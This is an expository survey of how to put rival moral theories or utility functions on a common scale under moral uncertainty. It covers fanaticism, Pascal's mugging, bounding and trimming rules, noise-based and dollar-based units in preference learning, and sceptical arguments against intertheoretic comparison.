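The total view is one of a family of views on which a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds a critical level. On the total view, that level is zero. An agent with credence in several of these views acts as if it held a single view whose critical level is the credence-weighted average of theirs. If most future lives would fall below that average, the agent opposes large populations as strongly as it would otherwise favor them. The estimates also depend on the assumed scale. Greaves and Ord find that a takeover is considerably harder under rules that equalize the candidates' spread of values,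 though it can still occur under some of these rules.

### When the scale itself is uncertain

An agent that does not know a candidate's scale might treat it as one more unknown quantity and average over it. Rare large values will then tend to determine the average. Suppose the scale of candidate 2, measured in units of candidate 1, has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the natural logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 3, the median scale is 1, and about two thirds of the probability lies between 1/20 and 20. The mean is much higher than the median:

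**mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2) = e^4.5 ≈ 90**

Scales above the mean have a combined probability of less than 7% but account for 93% of the mean. Half of the mean comes from scales above about 8,100, which have a combined probability of one in 740. If candidate 2 has a credence of 2% and the same stakes as candidate 1 at the median scale, averaging gives it nearly twice candidate 1's influence (0.02 × 90 against 0.98). Candidate 2's influence grows quickly as the agent becomes less sure of the scale. The mean is about 3,000 times the median when σ is 4, and about 270,000 times when σ is 5.

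The two-envelopes problem also arises here. Measured in units of candidate 2, candidate 1's scale is also lognormal with a σ of 3, so its mean is also 90. Whichever candidate serves as the unit, the other's influence is 90 times what it would be at the median. If the agent measures both candidates in some third unit, the one whose scale is less certain gains influence relative to the other. With a σ of 3 for one candidate and 1 for the other, that relative influence grows by a factor of about 55.

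The same difficulty arises for philosophers who think each moral theory comes with its own scale. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, discusses "amplifications" of a theory, which give the same verdicts for the same reasons but on which everything matters k times as much. Baker argues that little except raw intuition counts against them. Greaves and Ord think one can reasonably have a very low credence in such "hysterical" theories, but to keep the average scale finite, the credence must also fall by a factor of more than ten with each tenfold increase in k. If it only halves, each increase adds five times as much to the average as the one before, and the average is infinite.

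Doubt about the scale can sometimes prevent an unwelcome takeover. In *Doug's Lie*, an example from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Doug can save ten people by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a small credence in an absolutist view that nothing can justify lying. If a life matters equally on both views, the lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist view, so Doug should let the ten people die. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that he also give some credence to a scale on which the two views agree about how wrong lying is. By their figures, he should lie if that credence is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. Lying is the intuitive answer, but Doug reaches it because an unlikely version of utilitarianism, with far larger stakes than the ordinary one, takes over the decision.

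### Searching over many actions

The more actions an agent compares, the more likely it is to find one that scores extremely well on an unlikely candidate. Suppose one candidate has 1% credence and another has 99%, but the first candidate's values vary 1,000 times as widely across actions. After weighting by credence, they still vary about ten times as widely. Suppose also that the values follow bell curves and the candidates moderately disagree, with a correlation of −0.5. If the agent picks the action with the highest weighted total from ten random actions, its choice will on average be about 0.65 standard deviations worse than a typical action on the likely candidate. If it picks from a million, its choice will on average be about 2 standard deviations worse on the likely candidate and nearly 5 better on the unlikely one.

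A small set of options can also hide the problem. Suppose all actions have values between 0 and 1 on both candidates, except that one action in a million has a value of 1,000 on the unlikely one. That action scores at least 10, while an ordinary action scores at most 1. An agent that chooses among ten actions will almost never see such an action, but an agent that searches ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it, even if it is the worst action on the likely candidate.

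Other people can also add such an action to the agent's options. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, an unarmed mugger claims to have secret powers and offers any finite amount of utility in return for a wallet. However little the victim believes the mugger, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the option with the highest expected utility.

### Should the candidate with higher stakes prevail?

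One argument for letting the high-stakes candidate prevail is that more really is at stake under some theories, and an agent should represent those theories accurately. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out this argument, although they go on to develop the opposing one. Theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. Someone who complains that a friend is unfair to Kantian ethics might mean that the friend's credence in it is too low. But if that credence is right, it is not unfair for another theory to outweigh Kantian ethics.

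Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanatical verdicts has serious drawbacks. Suppose you trade a certain gain for one that is 99% as likely but vastly larger, and then keep making trades of this kind. Each trade seems to be an improvement, but after about 1,375 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in a million. Anyone who prefers the original gain must either reject one of the trades or deny that "better than" is transitive. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some arguments of this kind defeat only the less plausible moderate positions, and that others raise difficulties for fanatics too. Wilkinson's argument requires a common measure of value, so it applies to rival utility functions only if their gains are comparable.

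MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend the principle of equal say, which requires equally likely candidates to have equal influence. They want a method for handling moral doubt to be neutral between theories. If someone is very confident in any one theory, the method should not generally recommend actions that are terrible according to that theory. Szabo and colleagues add a political reason. In their example, a robot's credences reflect how many people support each view, and people are unlikely to trust a robot that ignores a view almost all of them hold.

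The case for letting high stakes determine the choice is strongest when the candidates share a unit. MacAskill and Ord's doctor, Susan, measures human and chimpanzee welfare in the same units, so a difference in stakes is part of what she believes. The near-absolutist's figure of 10^94 lives lacks this support, because it comes from choosing to match the views on the value of a life rather than on the wrongness of a lie. The reply that one cannot be unfair to a theory fails when the weights stand for people's shares of influence, because one can be unfair to the people who hold the theory.

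Greaves and Ord also distinguish between moderately low and extremely low credences. They compare the total view to a house fire, which is unlikely but worth insuring against, and think an honest inquirer should probably give the view a credence of at least 1%. By contrast, a tiny credence that it is extremely good to set cats on fire for fun should not govern anyone's choices. If expected value fails in such extreme cases, they suggest looking for a change to the rule that mainly affects those cases.

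### Bounding, dropping and trimming

An agent can limit an unlikely candidate's influence by changing the scales or by having the candidates bargain. Variance normalization, for instance, changes the scales so that every candidate has the same spread. Other remedies keep the scales and limit the effect of extreme utilities or small credences.

One response is to bound utility. Baker considers an agent with a credence of 1 in 100,000 in a fanatical theory and the rest in a moderate one. Action A is worth 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the fanatical one, while action B is worth 5 on the moderate theory and 1,000,000 on the fanatical one. Weighted by credence, A averages about 10 and B about 15, which favors B. Baker then replaces each value x with 100 × tanh(x/100), which stays close to x for small values but never exceeds 100. A now averages about 10 and B about 5, so the agent chooses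 A.

But a bound can also shrink large differences in stakes between two likely theories. Suppose A is better by 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence, and B is better by 10,000 on a theory with 51% credence. The ordinary average favours A by a wide margin, but with Baker's bound both differences shrink to about 100, and B wins by 51 to 49. Some theories are also inherently unbounded. On total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy life is as good as the last, however many there are already. The agent could instead treat the bound as its own risk aversion, but Baker points out that the agent may be unsure whether risk aversion is appropriate.

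MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that Doug should also have some credence in a view on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong. With infinite losses on both sides, he can no longer use the averages to decide what to do, and they argue that the same is true of every real decision. A bound makes infinite values manageable, but they have doubts about bounds, partly because a bound can make a decision depend oddly on facts about the past. They expect that whatever solution is best for extreme factual possibilities will also work for extreme moral theories.

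An agent could instead ignore every candidate whose credence is below some threshold. This would exclude exponential utilitarianism and the near-absolutist, but a threshold below 1% would not exclude the total view if Greaves and Ord are right about its credence. The result also depends on how the designer divides the candidates. With a threshold of 1%, the agent would ignore a view with 10% credence if the designer listed it as twenty variants with 0.5% each.

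Deleting a candidate is riskier, because Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of zero. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that even absolutism should keep some credence, since we can imagine evidence for it, such as all our intellectual peers coming to accept it after long reflection. An agent can instead ignore an unlikely candidate when it chooses but keep updating the candidate's credence. Baker also considers excluding only theories that the agent knows to be false. This may work for the mugger's story, but Baker doubts that anyone knows every high-stakes moral theory to be false.

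Szabo and colleagues propose trimming. For each action, the agent sorts the candidates by the value they give it, removes the lowest up to a total credence of k and the highest up to the same total, and averages the rest. With a k of 10%, the firefighting robot disregards the duty-based view and enters the left room. They call a rule k-fanatical if, for any original candidates and actions, one can add new candidates with a total credence of at most k that alone determine the ranking. They prove that ordinary averaging is k-fanatical for every k, however small. Trimming by k protects against new candidates only up to a total credence of k. Using each action's credence-weighted median value protects against any group with less than half of the credence.

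The median also ignores every other candidate once one has more than half of the credence. If Susan were 51% sure that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, the median rule would have her give the whole vial to the human patient. This gains one unit of welfare if she is right and loses 48 if she is wrong. Trimming also requires more information than averaging, because it compares the levels of the candidates' values as well as the differences, so their zero points matter. Suppose three equally likely candidates value one action at 0, 5 and 10, and a second action at 1, 3 and 10. The medians are 5 and 3, so the first action wins. Subtracting 10 from both of the third candidate's values changes none of its preferences, but the medians become 0 and 1, and the second action wins.

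*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) proposes adjusting the credences to fit the situation. In its example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a supply of insulin that many people may need. The robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast of how many lives the insulin would save is unreliable. It therefore multiplies its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it evaluates saving the insulin, then rescales the credences to sum to one. Utilitarianism's weight falls from 60% to about 13% for that action but stays at 60% for saving the patient.

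If the weights differ between actions, the robot can choose an action that is worse according to every candidate. In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, saving the insulin is worth 1 on one theory and 4 on another, while saving the patient is worth 0 and 3. Both theories favour saving the insulin, but with different weights for each action, saving the patient scores 2.61 and saving the insulin scores 2.2. They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not consider it a defect. However, the reversal depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's values, saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0.

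Szabo and Modgil leave open whether context makes fanaticism better or worse. Large enough stakes can outweigh a contextual factor just as they outweigh a low credence. For example, multiplying the credence in the near-absolutist view by 0.1 would make a lie as bad in expectation as losing about 10^93 lives, instead of 10^94.

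## Can evidence about people's choices fix the scales?

An agent would not have to choose its scales by convention if it could learn them from evidence, just as it learns which candidate is right. The traveller's preferences between cities could not determine a scale, because u and 4u + 1 rank every lottery in the same order. But that argument assumes that people always choose the option they prefer, and real people sometimes don't. They also spend money, and they make decisions while unsure of their own values. An agent that observes such behaviour has more evidence than a ranking alone.

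### Measuring utility in units of choice noise

Programs that infer what people want usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. One of the most common models of this kind is Boltzmann rationality, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines for long sequences of actions. In its simplest form, a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β·u), where u is the option's utility and β measures how consistent the person is. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if β is very large, she almost always takes the better option. With two options, the probability P that she picks x over y satisfies

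**β × [u(x) − u(y)] = ln(P / (1 − P))**

Suppose β is 1. If she picks x 73% of the time, the difference in utility is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If she picks it 95% of the time, the difference is about 2.9.

This seems to give utility a natural size. Suppose the traveller books Cardiff over Bangkok 73% of the time, and Bangkok over Amsterdam 95% of the time. With β at 1, the function 4u + 1 fits her bookings well, because its gaps between the cities are 1 and 3. The function u has gaps of 1/4 and 3/4, so it predicts 56% and 68%. If we treat the two functions as rival hypotheses, fifty bookings, half for each pair of cities, will typically shift the odds in favour of 4u + 1 by a factor of more than a thousand under Bayes' rule.

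However, u with a β of 4 predicts the same bookings as 4u + 1 with a β of 1, because the data determine only the product of β and u. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) makes this point about the models that economists fit to consumer choices. Since utility has no units, halving the noise in someone's choices is equivalent to doubling all her utilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) recovers a person's values from her choice probabilities by taking logarithms and dividing by β, which requires knowing β. Even then, her choices don't determine the zero points, because raising the value of every action in a situation by the same amount leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains.

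Designers usually set β to 1 for everyone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of pairwise comparisons, from a more general one, and lists a noise scale of exactly 1 among the assumptions the derivation needs. Using the same β for several candidate utility functions means assuming that the noise in the person's choices is equally large on a common scale of value, whichever candidate is right.

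Suppose a man orders the vegetarian dish 73% of the time. We can't tell from this frequency whether he cares a little about animals and chooses carefully, or cares ten times as much about animals and everything else on the menu and chooses ten times as carelessly. The economist William Stanley Jevons, in a passage quoted by Narens and Luce (1983), wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but he saw no way to detect the difference if the ratio were the same in all directions. We could detect such a difference from noise only if the noise did not grow in the same ratio.

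Completely consistent choices cause a further problem. If someone has picked x over y a hundred times out of a hundred, a larger difference in utility always fits her choices better, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. Programs avoid this by penalizing large utilities. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), for example, adds a penalty to keep its scores finite when choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The penalty then largely determines the scale. If it is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior for the difference, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difference after those hundred choices is about 3.4. With a standard deviation of 10, it is about 7.2. People often care most about the choices they never vary, so the designer's prior has the greatest influence where the scale matters most.

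### Does consistency show how much something matters?

Economists considered a similar unit, the just-noticeable difference, long before computer scientists did. It is the smallest change a person can detect with some fixed probability, typically 75%. Under the Boltzmann model with β at 1, the 75% threshold corresponds to a utility difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that just-noticeable increments of pleasure should count equally, whoever feels them.

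Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend this proposal with a model in which person i prefers x to y only if uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) exceeds a threshold δᵢ. They assume Consistency, the principle that if a change affects only one person's goods, society should prefer it exactly when that person does and be indifferent when she cannot tell the difference. From this they derive that society should add up people's utilities, each divided by that person's threshold (strictly, the sum holds for allocations that differ by whole numbers of thresholds).

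Their examples make the unit look sensible. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between a parking space and the door, while another driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer space. An extra dollar a day makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving but not to someone who spends $500 a day.

But people can notice a difference without caring about it. Argenziano and Gilboa themselves describe two people sharing a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur can perceive many steps of quality between the bottles and the other person very few, so the rule gives the connoisseur the fine bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa find this unfair because the connoisseur may have acquired refined taste by being rich, and they suggest extending the model over time, so that society can invest in educating the other person's palate. This helps with wine,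 but the rule still favours whoever has the finer perception in the end. Edgeworth accepted a harsher version of this result. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he argued that if people differed by nature in their capacity for pleasure, utilitarians would have to endorse a privileged class.

The unit also has formal problems. *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity* (Alexandrie, 2023) proves that Consistency conflicts with another plausible principle, that if society is indifferent to each of two changes affecting different people, it should be indifferent to both together. Suppose two people each gain 0.6 of a just-noticeable difference. Neither notices, so by Consistency society is indifferent to each gain. But the gains add up to 1.2, so a society that adds them and has a threshold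 of 1 prefers the combined change, even though neither person can detect it.

Ng, who derived a similar rule in 1975, accepts the rule but points out that choice data alone can support it only if public goods stay fixed and people care about nothing except their own consumption. Many of the candidates in this debate don't meet the second condition because they concern animals, strangers or future generations.

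Noise in choices also has causes unrelated to how much is at stake. Hess and Train point out that people look erratic when they respond to things the researcher has not recorded. A shopper who cares mainly about the colour of a fridge will seem almost indifferent to its price if the data omit colour. In one of their examples, buyers of efficient appliances respond to rebates and to cheap loans, and the two responses have a correlation of 0.3 across buyers. Some buyers may like both incentives, others may want rebates because they dislike borrowing, and some may choose more consistently than others. Hess and Train show that no model can separate these differences in consistency from the other two causes.

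Even in one individual, the noise can change while the values stay the same. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) let monkeys choose between varying amounts of two juices, and doubled or halved the range of amounts of one juice partway through a session. Over 220 sessions, the relative value of the juices hardly changed between the two halves (the average ratio was 1.006). But the neurons that encode the value of an offer adjust their sensitivity to the range available, and the monkeys came closer to the best possible payoff when the range was narrow. A drop of juice therefore seems to be worth more units of noise when only small amounts are on offer. An agent that used noise as its unit would conclude that the drop had become more important.

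An agent that serves many people often has too little data even to measure each person's noise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that everyone has the same β and that all utilities lie between 0 and 1. With many repeated comparisons from one person, an agent could recover her utilities, apart from the zero point. In practice each person may supply only one comparison, and the agent sees only how often each option wins.

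Suppose β is 5, a quarter of the people prefer x to y by 1, and the rest prefer y to x by 0.2. Option x is better on average, by 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. But the first group picks x 99% of the time and the second group picks it 27% of the time, so x wins only 45% of comparisons. The win rate understates the first group's preference, which is five times as strong, because a person can pick x at most 100% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person and β = 5, every method has some population for which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average utility.

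For a single person, the noise unit is still a reasonable default when the candidates concern similar everyday goods and she chooses among them under similar conditions. The unit cannot measure how strongly a moral theory favours an option, because a moral theory has no threshold of perception. If someone often gives in to temptation, her lapses are evidence about her self-control and do not make her moral views less demanding.

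### Giving a dollar the same value on every candidate

In a discussion below *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed giving one dollar the same value under every theory. Unlike scaling each theory by its best and worst possible outcomes, this prevents extremely remote possibilities from affecting the agent's behaviour. The agent can also use ordinary spending decisions to estimate how much utility a dollar buys under each theory.

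Christiano also raised the most obvious objection, which is that if a candidate gives money very little value, setting the value of a dollar to 1 greatly multiplies all its other values. Suppose a lie is as bad as losing $100 according to one candidate and as bad as losing $1 million according to another, because money matters so little on the second. With the dollar as the unit, a lie is 10,000 times as bad on the second candidate as on the first. Christiano suggested replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a small fraction of everything one owns. He was also less worried about giving a high weight to a theory on which extra resources achieve nothing, since following it would probably not require any. But the lying example shows that such a theory can still greatly constrain the agent by requiring it to refrain from certain actions.

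Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar is a local property of a utility function. Two candidates can agree about almost everything and still differ greatly about the next dollar, perhaps because, under one of them, money has just stopped helping. A comment on Armstrong's later post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* adds that measuring stakes in dollars assumes utility is roughly proportional to money over the relevant range. Christiano replied that most actual decisions also concern local changes. Diminishing returns connect the local value of money to its value over larger ranges, especially if one can gamble.

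Christiano then noticed a worse problem. Suppose the value of money spent on each candidate's aims grows with the logarithm of the amount. As the agent spends less on one candidate, an extra dollar is worth more on it. To keep that dollar's value at 1, the agent must shrink the candidate's scale, which leads it to spend even less on that candidate. For example, suppose an agent has credences of 60% and 40% and starts by dividing $100 equally. If it sets the scales at that division and then chooses the best division under those scales, it spends $60 and $40. Repeating the process moves it to about $69 and $31, then to $77 and $23. After ten rounds, the less likely candidate gets less than $2. Christiano concluded that the method still seemed sane for learning a person's values but not for moral uncertainty.

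An earlier proposal avoids this spiral by fixing the reference point. Nelson (2008) considered an agent that is unsure which of two worlds is real and has a different utility function for each. Nelson set the scales so that an agent with equal credences would spend half its resources on each. In the logarithmic example, this gives both candidates the same scale permanently, so an agent with credences of 60% and 40% spends $60 and $40 and keeps that split. The agent can then evaluate actions that help under one candidate and harm under the other. But Nelson stipulated the even split, which is close to equal say, and no observation of anyone's behaviour supports it. The proposal also needs diminishing returns. If every dollar did the same amount of good, an agent with equal credences and equal scales would be indifferent between all ways of dividing the money, and a slight change in its credences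 would make it spend everything on one candidate.

The basket of goods works best when all the candidates describe one person's ordinary wants. Such candidates usually agree that more resources are useful, and a small increase in her resources is plausibly about equally good for her on each. We have no similar reason to think that the basket is worth as much on a view where only honesty matters as it is on a utilitarian view.

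### Asking how the person would choose while unsure

An agent could also ask people directly how they weigh one candidate against another. Suppose someone deciding on lunch has a credence of 0.7 that eating meat is fine, in which case a burger is better than a salad because it tastes better. Her credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.3. If the difference between the two meals is 1 on the first candidate and k on the second, her options look like this:

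| Candidate | Credence | Burger | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is fine | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Eating meat is wrong | 0.3 | 0 | k |
| Credence-weighted average | | 0.7 | 0.3k |

She should choose the salad if 0.3k is greater than 0.7, that is, if k is above 7/3 (about 2.33). If she is indifferent, k is 7/3. People who are unsure about meat really do make this choice, unlike the shopper's comparison of apples and bananas across candidates.

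With more candidates, the same idea gives a system of equations. If she is indifferent between options x and y, then

**Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ × [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)] = 0**

where pᵢ is her credence in candidate i and aᵢ is its scale. Multiplying all the scales by one number changes nothing, so the agent can set one of them to 1. With n candidates, that leaves n − 1 scales to find, and n − 1 independent indifferences are enough to find them. Ten candidates need nine answers, if the questions connect all the candidates.

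Any further answer can be used to check the earlier ones. Suppose her answers imply that the second candidate's scale is twice the first's and the third's is three times the second's. When she is unsure only between the first and the third, she should weigh the third six times as heavily as the first. If she weighs it only four times as heavily, at least one of her answers is wrong, or she has no stable exchange rate between the candidates.

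The agent has to know which credences she is using, because she would also be indifferent if they were 0.5 each and k were 1. One way around this is to ask how probable it must be that eating meat is wrong for her to switch to the salad. If that probability is q, then k is (1 − q)/q. For example, k is 7/3 if q is 30%, and 9 if q is 10%.

Every rule for setting scales implies an answer to this question. For example, a rule that gives both candidates a range of 1 between these two meals implies that she should switch at exactly 50%. If she has thought about it and would switch at 10%, the rule overrides her preference. This is a good reason to ask her first and use a general rule only where she has no answer.

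Often she will have no answer. People are used to trading off taste against price, but few have a settled view on how likely it must be that eating meat is wrong before that outweighs a nicer lunch. Someone may say 10% today and 30% tomorrow, which changes k by a factor of almost four. The agent can still treat such answers as noisy evidence, but averaging over the resulting values of k brings back the two-envelopes problem. Her answers also show how she weighs the candidates, and her weighting could be mistaken if the question is what is right rather than what she wants. Philosophers have proposed axioms that such preferences should satisfy, but axioms can only make her answers consistent with one another.

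### Stakes that never appear in the data

Noise in people's choices provides little information about the size of large differences in utility, even when people face them. With β at 1, a person whose options differ by 10 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices, and if they differ by 20, about once in 485 million. A program with data on a million choices between the same two options could hardly measure a difference much above 14, because the data would probably contain no mistakes. It could measure a larger difference by adding up small steps between intermediate options, or by using choices about gambles with a small chance of the extreme outcome. But people must have faced those steps or gambles, and nobody has made a series of choices leading from today's population to one of 10^100 people.

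Matching the candidates on familiar choices can even help an extreme candidate determine the decision. With a common β, all candidates that fit a well-measured choice must assign about the same utility difference to its options. Likewise, using the dollar as the unit makes the candidates assign about the same value to small amounts of money. The candidates then differ only on outcomes outside the data. Suppose two candidates fit someone's everyday behaviour equally well, but an unprecedented action is better than the alternative by 10 on the first and worse by a million on the second. Even if the second has a credence of only 1 in 10,000, its weighted stakes are 100, against about 10 for the first, so it determines the decision. More observations of the person's everyday behaviour will not lower its credence, because both candidates predict that behaviour equally well.

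The agent can ask her about the unprecedented action, but then it depends on her guess about a situation she has never faced. A mistaken guess also matters more there. If the lunch eater says she would switch at 10% when on reflection she would have said 30%, the agent may serve her a salad she did not need. But if someone says a one-in-a-million chance would be enough to give up space settlement, when on reflection she would have said one in a thousand, the agent overstates one candidate's relative scale by a factor of 1,000.

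## Do rival theories of value share a common unit?

A person's choices and answers can show how heavily she weighs one moral theory against another, but her weighting, like her credences, may be wrong. It can be wrong only if there is a fact about how much is at stake on each theory. Sceptics about intertheoretic comparison think there is never, or almost never, such a fact. If they are right, averaging over moral theories is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius, a comparison the philosopher Jennifer Carr makes in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*.

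### Why the sceptics think there is no exchange rate

An agent may be unsure whether only happiness or only virtue has value in itself. On the first theory, no amount of virtue makes up for lost happiness, and on the second, no amount of happiness makes up for lost virtue, so neither theory gives a rate for trading one for the other. James Hudson argued in 1989 that hedging between moral theories is impossible because they lack a common measure, and Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that the judgments of different ethical theories are not comparable.

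The most general sceptical argument, which MacAskill and colleagues in *Moral Uncertainty* trace to Ittay Nissan-Rozen, relies on the fact that a ranking of lotteries does not determine a unit. If a theory consists only of such a ranking, its unit is arbitrary, and asking whether that unit is larger than another theory's is meaningless.

Other sceptics argue from cases. John Broome thinks comparisons between theories are almost always impossible and gives total and average utilitarianism as an example. Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the present average is 1, the policy gains 6 billion units on the total view (24 billion × 0.5 − 6 billion × 1) and loses half a unit on the average view. If the agent treats a unit of total happiness and a unit of average happiness as equal, it should adopt the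 policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden finds this crazy and argues that no other scale helps, because for a given fall in average happiness, the average view will dominate when the increase in population is small enough, and the total view when it is large enough.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would accept an argument of this kind about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. But it would have been absurd to conclude from this that the destruction of the planet would be less bad if Teller was right. This is a good answer to the complaint that one theory dominates, but it doesn't help to choose between the possible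 scales.

They also point out that people compare moral views all the time. If Peter Singer is right about our duties to the poor, our obligation to give is much stronger than if he is wrong. James may think extramarital sex a minor wrong while Jane thinks it an abomination. A sceptic could read these remarks as only about rank, with James placing extramarital sex around the 40th percentile of acts and Jane around the 20th. But rank cannot explain why someone who thinks chickens probably have no rights should still avoid ordering chicken. That seems to be because she would lose little by abstaining and might do something much worse by eating it.

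These examples count against the claim that all comparisons between theories are meaningless. But the clearest examples involve views that differ on a single issue, so they give less support to comparisons between theories as different as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. MacAskill and colleagues allow that some pairs of theories may be incomparable.

### Following the most credible theory

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend My Favourite Theory, the rule of doing what the theory with the highest credence recommends. The rule needs no comparisons of value between theories, but it ignores how much is at stake on every other theory. If credence is split between two theories, a shift from 51–49 to 49–51 can reverse every decision on which they disagree.

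Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, shows that following only the likeliest theory also goes wrong when that theory ranks two options equally. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and the options are equally good on the 60% theory, but the first is better on the 40% theory. Choosing the first option can only be an improvement, but the rule treats the two as equal. Letting the 40% theory break ties fixes this, but the agent will then accept any loss on that theory, however terrible, to avoid the slightest loss on the 60% theory. The agent will do so even to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of that slight loss, which violates the Continuity condition of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

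Like a credence threshold, the rule also depends on how one divides the theories. It chooses a theory with 60% credence over a rival with 40%, but if someone splits the first theory into two versions with 30% each, it chooses the rival, even when both versions recommend the same action. These faults are a reason to want comparisons between theories, but they are not evidence that theories can be compared.

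### Matching theories where they agree

Jacob Ross proposed in 2006 finding a pair of options that differ in value by the same amount on both theories, and using that difference as the common unit. This is natural when the theories share most of their content, like Susan's, which differ only over whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts.

Agreement is harder to define when the theories share less. Andrew Sepielli proposed a formal test in 2009: if the gap between A and B stands in the same ratio to the gap between B and C on both theories, then the gap between A and B is the same size on both. MacAskill and colleagues show that this test gives contradictory results. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live another nine years if the agent saves her. A utilitarian values each life by its total years, while a prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had less, uses the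 square root of that total. On both theories, saving the second woman adds as much as saving the first, so the test applies. Saving Annie is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory, so in this case the test makes one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian units.

If both women are 64 instead, saving Annie is still worth 9 on the utilitarian theory but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian theory, so one prioritarian unit now equals about 17 utilitarian units. Sepielli later withdrew the proposal because of this objection.

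Average and total utilitarianism raise the same problem, because their relative stakes depend on the population at which one matches them, and in Hedden's example they depend on it heavily. The table gives the stakes in units of the total view, assuming that an extra unit of happiness for one person counts equally on both views at the population shown.

| Population at which the views match | Gain from the policy, total view | Loss from the policy, average view | Credence in the average view above which the agent rejects the policy |
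|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 billion | 0.5 | 99.9999999916% |
| 6 billion | 6 billion | 3 billion | 67% |
| 24 billion | 6 billion | 12 billion | 33% |

Because the policy changes the population, matching the two views at the actual population could mean matching them before or after the change. An agent that gives the views equal credence will adopt the policy in the first case and reject it in the second.

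A trivial choice doesn't work as the unit either. MacAskill and colleagues consider the choice between drinking a cup of tea and continuing to write, which affects only the person who makes it. But on the average view, the value of enjoying the tea depends on the size of the population. Sepielli also suggested defining the unit with paradigm cases, such as the difference between listening to music and killing for fun, much as a metal cylinder in France once defined the kilogram. But an egoist and a utilitarian disagree about the size of that difference too.

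Christian Tarsney looks for shared kinds of reasons instead of shared differences. If pleasure and beauty have value on one theory, and beauty and knowledge on another, then other things being equal a unit of beauty should count the same on both. Tarsney also defends using a theory with several values as a bridge between theories, which would answer Hudson in some cases. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Abel is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but he is sure that if both do, the accomplishment from one option is worth 200 and the pleasure from another is worth 100. He can reasonably use this 2-to-1 ratio to compare the theory on which only accomplishment matters with the theory on which only pleasure does. Beth, by contrast, thinks that if both have value they are incomparable, so she has no bridge.

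Even when bridges exist, they can imply different exchange rates. Suppose pleasure and knowledge count equally on one theory, knowledge and beauty count equally on a second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. Going through knowledge makes a unit of beauty worth only one unit of pleasure. Tarsney answers that someone with credence in all three theories needs a further belief that explains why pleasure or beauty matters more on one of them. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, since the sceptic denies that she needs one. Tarsney's proposal may therefore fail as a reply to the sceptic. But someone who already accepts some comparisons could still use it as a default, making an exception where two routes conflict.

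### Is there a universal scale of value?

MacAskill himself proposes that choice-worthiness is a quantity with a size of its own, like electric charge. As Carr describes the analogy, the unit of charge is arbitrary, but whether one object has more charge than another is a fact about the objects. If moral value works the same way, two theories can rank every option and every lottery identically and still differ in strength.

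MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a woman called Sophie, who at first thinks that the welfare of her family and friends matters more than that of strangers, say three times as much. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare counts equally. She may have concluded that personal relationships add no value, so her family's welfare drops from 3 to 1, or that she stands in a valuable relationship to everybody, so strangers' welfare rises from 1 to 3. Either change makes her a utilitarian with the same ranking of options, but everything matters three times as much after the second change as after the first.

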